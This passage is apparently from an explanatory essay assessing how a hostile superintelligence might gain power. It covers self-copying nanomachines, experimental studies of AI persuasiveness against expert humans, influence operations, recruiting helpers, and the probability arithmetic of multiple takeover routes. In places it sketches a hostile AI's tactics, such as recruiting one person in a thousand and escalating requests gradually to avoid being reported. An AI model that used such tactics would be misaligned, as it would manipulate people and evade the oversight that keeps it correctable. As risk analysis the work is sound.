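Biological molecules assemble themselves, which avoids the problem of placing parts one at a time. In DNA origami, researchers choose strands of DNA that fold into a planned shape when mixed in water. They can make enormous numbers of copies of the shape in a single test tube at around room temperature. titotal lists spheres, cubes and tiny flasks among the results, and describes a DNA robot that one team used against tumours in mice.

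Protein design has also advanced quickly. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature, and researchers have since used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (section 4). Better thinking clearly replaces some experiments in this field, though laboratories still have to make and test the designs, many of which fail. The first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario therefore looks much more realistic than it did when he began writing about nanotechnology.

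The later stages have not become as realistic. DNA and proteins are soft and fall apart when they get too hot, and nobody has used them to build a factory for harder materials. An AI could stop at the first stage and try to make something dangerous from biological parts alone. But that would be a biological weapon, and people already have some defences against those, including checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines.

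### From a design to a weapon

To turn even a complete and correct design for a self-copying machine into a weapon, somebody would have to build the first machine with existing tools, and it would then have to make a great many more. Suppose each machine weighed about as much as a bacterium, a trillionth of a gram. A tonne of them would be about a billion billion machines, which takes 60 doublings. That would take two months if the number doubled every day, or five years if it doubled every month. How much warning people got would therefore depend on the copying speed, which nobody can calculate in advance.

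The machines would also need energy and materials. Drexler's desktop factory would be supplied with electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as natural gas. A machine operating outdoors would have to collect both energy and materials from its surroundings and still have room for the equipment to copy itself. This is possible, because algae do it, but their growth often stops when they run short of light or some nutrient. A better design might use energy more efficiently, but it still could not grow without fuel or materials.

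An AI could avoid this difficulty by keeping the factory indoors and using it to make weapons that do not copy themselves. But such a factory would need a building, deliveries and a power supply, and people could find it and switch it off. It would be most dangerous in the hands of a government, which could protect the site and would want the weapons. Drexler wrote in 2003 that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect be disarming itself.

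Machines that spread would have to survive sunlight, water, oxygen and temperature changes, which a tool in a cold vacuum chamber does not face. They would also encounter living things that have competed for the same resources for billions of years. The AI could test some of this in a laboratory, but it could not test a worldwide attack without starting one. If the first version did not work well enough, people could study samples of it before the AI could release a second.

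## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people in experiments?

An AI that could talk people into helping it could get a laboratory or a password from them, without having to build or steal one. Persuasion is also much easier to study than nanotechnology, because today's models can already hold a conversation. Researchers can compare them with skilled people and measure who changes more minds.

### How the experiments work

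A typical experiment starts by asking people how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages with a persuader for around ten minutes and rate the statement again. The researchers randomly assign other participants to chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups:

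effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after an unrelated chat

Suppose both groups start at 50 on average, and the first finishes at 62 and the second at 52. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because ratings would apparently have risen by 2 points without any persuasion. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

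### Early results

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. They first reported that these personal details had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to GPT-4 could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

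Liu and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders who were paid for steering quiz takers towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The quiz takers were paid for answering correctly. They chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans.

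Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point with each further question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards. The human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. An AI may therefore find it harder to deceive the same person repeatedly than to deceive them once.

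Another comparison was close to a draw. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal written debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing. The raters read debates between two other parties, whereas most persuasion experiments measure the effect on someone taking part in the conversation. The model, from 2024, was also old by the time the results came out.

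### Champions against newer models

The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford, AISI and other institutions. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of its four experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

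Hackenburg and colleagues recruited three groups of skilled people to compete with AI. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. The second group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue for. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

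| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
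| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics, £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. The gap between the AI and the elite debaters was about as large as the gap between the debaters and random members of the public, so the AI was well outside the normal human range on this task. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

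A few exceptional people could have beaten the AI without raising their group's average much. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Most people held too few conversations for a precise individual estimate, but a second analysis that treated each person separately found no more people who seemed to beat the AI than chance would produce.

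The contest favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, though canvassers usually work face to face. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped people from using answers they had prepared. The human persuaders also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Experienced negotiators or salespeople might have done better, as might friends of the person being persuaded.

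### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily have been luck. The AI still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before the coaching. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments, while the 6.0 uses only the first.)

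Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly worked much better. The AI normally sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

The researchers think the AI is usually more persuasive because it can fit in more information. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as statistics or statements about what a law does. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

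The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, with an R² of 0.75. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. If people can't tell which claims are false, an AI's accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs it, or on the AI itself if nobody controls it.

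### Volume or insight?

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing a lot, quickly, about the topic. When it had to write as little and as slowly as a person, it did as well as a coached champion, which is impressive but not superhuman. Nothing in these experiments resembles the incomprehensible moves that Yudkowsky expects from a superintelligence, let alone the trance-inducing hums in the *Superintelligence FAQ*.

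The AI's advantage in speed and volume would also matter outside an experiment, where it would have no reason to slow itself down, but people's reading speed limits how much further that advantage can grow. A typical conversation with the unrestricted AI had about six and a half replies, or roughly 1,900 words. Many adults read around 240 words a minute, so they would need about eight minutes to read all of it, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, including the time people spent writing. Even if a superintelligence wrote a thousand times faster, it would have to choose better things to say to persuade people much better in the same time.

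There are several reasons to be careful about the volume explanation:

- Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Short messages also leave less room to answer an objection or sound sympathetic. People felt less understood by the restricted AI, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further.
- They had instructed the models to persuade by providing information. A limit on words may hurt that method more than others.
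- The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might just look convincing. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds persuasive. If that is what matters, an AI that understood people better could go straight to that argument and would need far fewer words.

Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in the quiz to its confident wording. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. But in the later experiments the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and still won. Confident wording may have helped in the quiz, where people had only a short exchange to decide which of two answers to trust, but it can't explain the result against the debaters.

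### Bigger models and personal details

If persuasion depended mostly on insight into people, bigger models and models with personal information about the people they talk to should be much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that was later published in *Science*, tested both predictions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models.

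Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, so

gain ≈ 1.59 · log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train the smaller and the larger model. At this rate, a gain of 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Nobody should use the formula to predict what a superintelligence could do, because computing power is only a rough guide to intelligence and the data end with models from early 2025. Later stages of training can also matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

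Personal details helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included information such as age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

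These results are evidence against the popular fear that an AI could manipulate anyone once it knew a few facts about them. They are less reassuring about an AI that had read years of someone's private messages, which would reveal far more than age and party. A model can also adapt to what a person says during the conversation, so even the models given no personal details had some information to use.

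Instructions made more difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods from psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Either these methods are not very effective in a text chat, or the models were bad at using them, in which case a more intelligent system might get more out of them.

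To make models better at choosing what to say, the researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had it pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available files. A small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The method could choose only from replies the original model produced, so the possible gains from better choices may be larger than those measured.

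Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining everything that seemed to work would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. False claims did not seem to be the reason for its success, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

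### Choosing a candidate

People usually know and care more about presidential candidates than about the details of transport policy. Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

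*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations increased support for the AI's candidate by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. AIhub reports that the AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the usual effect of political advertising. A shift of that size could decide a close election if it affected enough people, but it would leave most Trump voters supporting Trump.

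In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. Voters had probably heard much less about that proposal than about Trump, so the AI could give them more new information. The later experiments with the debaters fit this explanation. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An AI may have the most difficulty changing people's minds about things they already know well, including their own jobs.

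Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects do not seem to depend on hiding its intent. Trust still matters, though, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

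### Signing petitions and giving money

A hostile AI would usually need people to act for it, not only agree with it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something else.

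Across models and strategies, there was no clear relationship between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

The number of claims may explain why AI is good at changing opinions, but given these results, it probably doesn't explain why people act. Much of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause but had not yet done anything about it. An AI could make good use of this to mobilise an existing movement, but it would help less with a plan that almost everyone opposes.

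The debater study's fourth experiment compared AI with professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus they had earned. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

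This is good evidence that AI can beat professionals at more than changing survey answers, although the canvassers again had to work by text. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants rated it above the canvassers on every question, including how much it moved them emotionally and how much it helped them plan to give. But people who have just decided to donate may remember the conversation more favourably. The researchers did not test a slower AI here, so it is unclear whether slowing it down would have removed its lead over the canvassers, as it did with the debaters.

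The requests were also small and respectable, such as giving 20 pence to a children's charity or signing a petition the person agreed with. Someone who helped an AI get into a guarded building could lose their job or their freedom, and researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real consequences. Criminals do persuade some people to take risks like that, so an AI might be able to as well. But an AI that is three times as good as a canvasser at raising small donations may not have the same advantage in recruiting a traitor.

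## Does persuasive skill give influence over whole populations?

The experiments in section 8 measured what one conversation does to one person. An AI that wanted to gain power through persuasion might have any of three aims:

- It might try to shift the opinions of a whole population, for example before a referendum. A small effect would be enough if it reached a great many people and lasted until they voted.
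- It might try to win over a few people in key positions, such as a minister or the head of a laboratory. It would then need a large effect on those particular people, and some way to reach them.
- It might contact huge numbers of people in search of a few willing helpers. Nearly everyone could turn it down, as long as the people who agreed were useful and the rest did not raise the alarm.

Average effects are most informative about mass opinion. If an AI moves people by 13 points on average, we still don't know whether it could win over a particular minister, or whether one person in a thousand would break the law for it.

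### How quickly opinions drift back

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed British policies with an AI or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

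The remaining 1.9 points suggest that some people really changed their minds, since anyone who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have forgotten their answer by then. But about 85% of the effect had disappeared. Much of the loss may happen early. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

To see what this means for a country, multiply the share of people the AI reaches by its effect on each of them. Suppose that 1 million of a country's 50 million adults have one such conversation. Average agreement in the whole country moves by 12.9/50, or about 0.26 points, and months later by only about 0.04. No ordinary opinion poll could detect either change. The results for larger audiences are:

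| Adults reached, out of 50 million | Average shift at once | Average shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.26 points | 0.04 points |
| 10 million | 2.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 million | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

An AI that reached half the country in the week before a referendum could well change the result, even if the effect soon faded. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, which makes this more plausible. A popular chatbot already has an audience that an escaped AI would have to build from nothing. However, most people ask chatbots about other things, and somebody would notice if one kept changing the subject to politics. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to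 Grok's instructions. A slight slant in answers to political questions would be harder to spot, but it would probably also persuade fewer people.

Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. If each one has an effect e, and a share r of the effect survives until the next, the total approaches

e / (1 − r)

If conversations took place monthly, each added 12.9 points, and 40% of the effect survived each month, the total effect would level off at 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because the AI would presumably use its best arguments early. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video could have an effect for up to a week, but the assumption is hard to test because, according to the same paper, measuring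 how the effects of repeated messages add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

The best field evidence on repeated persuasion comes from advertising. The essay *Don't Panic Yet*, which argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, describes an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. Repeated conversations might have a larger cumulative effect, since adverts can't answer questions, but the result is a reason not to estimate mass influence by multiplying a small effect by a large number of contacts.

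### Reach and attention

Several of the barriers that Hackenburg and colleagues list have little to do with how persuasive the AI is. Websites and messaging services may stop it from opening accounts. People have limited attention, and outside a paid survey few would spend 14 minutes discussing transport policy with a stranger. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from an AI, though so far labelling messages as AI-generated does not seem to make them less persuasive.

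Ben Tappin, who worked on both studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the size of the audience usually matters more than the quality of the message. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but it is rarely tens of times as persuasive per person. The AI in section 8 was about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters, so a debater with twice the AI's audience would have had more total influence.

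A superintelligence might also be very good at attracting an audience. But it would have to compete for people's limited time with everyone else who wants their attention, including other AIs.

### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have long spent heavily on trying to persuade whole populations. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on adverts, letters, phone calls and visits from canvassers. Their best estimate is that these methods have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

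The two sides' efforts cancelling out can't explain the result, because the researchers in these experiments chose at random which voters a campaign would contact, and its opponents could not tell which voters those were. Kalla and Broockman think that voters have usually heard the arguments already, and that knowing a candidate's party is enough for most of them to decide. Contact many months before an election often has an effect, but the effect fades before people vote. Campaigns can also persuade people in primaries and referendums, where the ballot does not show them which side is their party's.

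These experiments predate modern chatbots, so they can't rule out that AI would do better. The election experiments in section 8 found a small effect on support for presidential candidates, though only among people who had agreed to have the conversation, and a much larger effect on support for a little-known proposal. An AI would probably have more success with an obscure question that no party has taken up than with a choice between two famous politicians. One example is a technical rule about data centres, which can matter a great deal to an AI.

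### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. His review *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) describes how people check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives an evolutionary reason for this. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that these habits make people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

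Mercier's account explains why adverts have so little effect, but it is less reassuring about conversations with AI. He thinks people reject most of what they read partly because they cannot argue with the writer. When they can argue back and are given a good argument, they often change their minds. A chatbot can answer every objection, and participants in section 8 could hardly tell its false claims from its true ones. A superintelligence could presumably make bad arguments look good more often than current chatbots do.

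Mercier also points out that people may not act on what they say they believe. Someone who had seen their boss destroying evidence of a crime would probably be frightened and keep quiet, but people who think the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks often say so loudly, as if they had nothing to fear from the agency. An AI could therefore spread a belief widely without getting many people to take risks because of it.

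### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Governments already use AI in secret propaganda. In October 2026, the Russian operation Storm-1516 posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operation often films actors and uses AI to swap their faces. The account that first posted the videos was a month old, with few followers. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. That video got about 857,000 views within 24 hours.

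The three large accounts probably drew more of the views than the AI did, which supports Tappin's argument. The view count may also overstate the audience. A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts (Political Wire, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). People who watch a video also may not believe it.

The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six American election campaigns between August and October. According to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, about one post in nine seemed to come from fake or coordinated accounts, some run by people rather than software. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, which suggests that few people saw the fake posts there. Cyabra found no evidence that the fake posts changed any votes.

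OpenAI grades the operations it catches on a six-level scale. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it gave the lowest grade to a group of accounts with possible links to Chinese influence efforts, because the group stayed on one platform and there was no sign that its posts spread further. Companies and researchers can only grade the operations they find, so the most successful ones may be missing from the record.

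Political scientists led by Brendan Nyhan conclude in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that it will remain difficult to change public opinion for long, even with AI. They expect AI to make the biggest difference to groups that could not previously afford to produce much propaganda. The campaigns so far fit this view, but humans planned them, and a superintelligence might plan better ones. Developers can also make their models refuse such work, though this gives no protection if an AI is running the campaign for itself. ChatGPT, for example, declined to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

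### Winning over a few people who matter

An AI that persuaded the right minister might not need to persuade the public. Ministers have staff who deal with messages from strangers, but a chatbot the minister already uses would not have to get past them. In 2025, the Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said that he often asked ChatGPT and a rival French chatbot for a second opinion. A chatbot used this way could try to persuade its user every day and learn from what worked.

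Impersonating other people would also help an AI persuade. In early 2024, fraudsters held a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, using AI to imitate the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee sent them about $25 million. The employee seems to have trusted the request because of who appeared to be making it, so the fraudsters relied on the authority that section 3 describes. They needed a convincing imitation and knowledge of how the firm worked, but not superhuman arguments. Arup could have prevented the loss with a simple rule, such as requiring employees to phone the finance chief back before making large payments.

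Governments also try to influence people who have their own audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The influencer already held these views and did not need to be persuaded.

Many important decisions need several people to agree. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each member of a nine-person committee, independently of the others, it has only about a 2% chance of winning a majority. If the members follow a respected chair, the AI may need to persuade only the chair, which it has a 20% chance of doing. How far persuasion would get an AI therefore depends partly on how the institution makes decisions.

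### One person in a thousand

People who think superhuman persuasion is dangerous can accept nearly all the evidence on mass opinion and still reply that averages don't show the few people who are persuaded to act. An AI could hold a million conversations, as many as a hundred of the canvassers in section 8 combined had held in their careers so far. If one person in a thousand did what it asked, it would have a thousand helpers. One in a thousand is an illustrative figure, and the true one would depend on what the AI asked for.

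Some evidence suggests that such a minority exists. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. People who are attached to a chatbot don't necessarily obey it, but attachment sometimes contributes to extreme acts. On Christmas Day 2021, a man with a crossbow got into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, which had encouraged him. He was seriously mentally ill, and police arrested him before he reached anyone.

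Fraud is better evidence that persuasion can get people to act against their own interests. Americans reported losing more than $1 billion to romance scams in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, and humans did most of the scamming. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams among the operations that used ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that these schemes follow long-standing tactics. AI mainly lets a scammer keep up more conversations at once. In a few old role-play tests, a person acting as a confined AI sometimes talked a person acting as its guard into releasing it, but the players kept the conversations secret.

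An AI could look for susceptible people systematically. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. This is a large improvement, because the average effect in general elections is zero. But the method worked only in some elections, and finding the right groups took large experiments. An AI that held millions of conversations would already have the data for such experiments.

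A thousand willing people would be enough to open bank accounts, receive parcels or run software on their computers, but they would be less useful to an AI that needed particular skills. If one adult in 10,000 can work in a suitable laboratory, a million random contacts will include about 100 such people. If one in a thousand of them agrees to help, the AI will recruit 0.1 people on average. It would have to find about 1,000 people with the right skills to expect even one helper, and some plans need several who can work together.

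The people who refuse are a danger to the AI as well. If 1% of them told the police, a journalist or an AI company, there would be nearly 10,000 reports. An AI could reduce this risk by starting with harmless requests and revealing more only to people who had already agreed to several. That would take longer, and any of those people could still change their mind.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

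In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. Results from 2026 seem at first to count against this prediction. AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing opinions, and it raised three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

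But people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and many like giving 20 pence to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give away a bonus. The quiz in section 8 is a better test, because people lost money when they followed bad advice, and they followed Claude's bad advice more often than the human persuaders'. However, those persuaders were paid members of the public, not trained professionals. The debaters and canvassers also worked alone, and the coaching tool helped the debaters only before their conversations.

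So the prediction is still unresolved, but the broader expectation behind it, that trained people can keep up with AI at persuasion, has failed for text conversations in which the AI can write as much as it likes. Researchers could run a fairer test by having teams of experienced salespeople compete with an AI to persuade people to hand over, say, £50. That would still test whether people will knowingly give up something they value, whereas a hostile AI could often lie about what it was asking for, as scammers do.

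### When another AI argues back

A hostile AI would probably not be the only persuasive one. If two equally skilled AIs argued opposite sides to the same people, their effects might roughly cancel out. If they reached different people, the one with the larger audience would have more effect. For example, if one reached 2 million people in the country of 50 million and the other reached 1 million, the net shift would be about 0.26 points in favour of the first. Hackenburg and colleagues write that if everyone can use the best models, the companies that make them may gain the most influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

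A rival could also attack the AI's reputation instead of its arguments. ChatGPT is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased (section 8). In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), these people also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly. So the attack might also make people less willing to listen to an honest AI's warnings.

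Counter-arguments work best in public, where each side can see what the other is saying. If an AI is recruiting somebody in a private chat, nobody else knows there is anything to answer. The person could ask a different AI model whether the messages look like a scam, and it might well recognise one. But people who have become attached to whoever is writing to them may not want to ask. Victims of romance fraud sometimes keep sending money after their bank and their children have warned them.

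## Does it matter if one route fails when there are others?

Someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity can accept that launch codes are hard to guess, that nobody has built a self-copying machine, and that most people drift back to their old opinions after talking to a chatbot. They can still reply that the AI would need only one plan to work. Sotala's *Disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk* argues that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that an AI that can do science and engineering might have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that several of these would each be enough for it to outperform us quickly.

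### The arithmetic of steps and routes

A plan fails if any of its steps fails, whereas a set of alternative plans fails only if all of them do. Suppose an AI has n plans of k steps each, and every step has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. Its chance of succeeding with at least one plan is

P = 1 − (1 − p^k)^n

The table gives results for four plans of five steps. All the probabilities are invented to illustrate the logic.

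| Assumption | A given plan works | At least one of four works |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is 50% likely | 3% | 12% |
| Every step is 90% likely | 59% | 97% |
| All plans share one step that is 50% likely, and the other steps are 90% likely | 33% | 49% |
| Either every step is 90% likely or every step is 10% likely, and we don't know which | 30% | 49% |

In the first two rows, each step's chance of success matters more than the number of plans. If each step had a 50% chance, an AI that doubled its plans from four to eight would raise the chance that at least one works from 12% to 22%. If it kept four plans but raised each step's chance to 60%, that figure would rise to 28%.

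In the third row, every plan depends on the same step, such as gaining access unnoticed. A thousand more plans could not raise the total above 50%, because they would all fail if that step failed. Defenders would therefore gain most by making the shared step harder. Halving its chance of success would lower the total from 49% to 25%, while making one of the four plans impossible would lower it only to 48%. Likewise, refuting one scenario usually achieves little unless the others fail for the same reason.

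The advantages on MIRI's list are mostly advantages in thinking, so they don't help much if all the plans share an obstacle of some other kind. But it is hard to name an obstacle common to every plan. An AI breaking into a military network needs to go unnoticed, while a popular chatbot could try to persuade its users openly. Perhaps the only requirement that nearly all plans share is that people don't shut the AI down while they still can.

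### Are the steps independent?

Yudkowsky thinks people often get very low probabilities by multiplying steps carelessly, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% a stage, Trump's chance of winning was under 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky's main objection is that forecasters should estimate the probability of each stage as if all the earlier ones had been passed. A candidate who has already won several primaries is probably more popular than the forecaster thought.

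The same applies to an AI. If it has already got into a well-guarded network unnoticed, it is probably very capable, so it is likely to do better at the next step too. In the last row of the table, the average chance that a step succeeds is 50%, as in the first row, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 49% instead of 12%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who is unsure how much superintelligence could do should therefore not treat the steps as independent.

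However, this example assumes that greater intelligence improves every step. The evidence so far suggests that it would help a great deal with finding software flaws, much less with growing cells, and not at all with guessing a random code. If intelligence raised the chance of success to 99% for four steps but left the fifth at 10%, the whole plan would still have less than a 10% chance of working.

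Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that anyone can push a probability towards zero by dividing an event into enough stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing enough routes can push it towards certainty. Twenty stages at 80% each give about 1%, while twenty routes at 10% each give about 88%. Most people would find 80% and 10% reasonable guesses for something they knew little about, so neither total is very informative.

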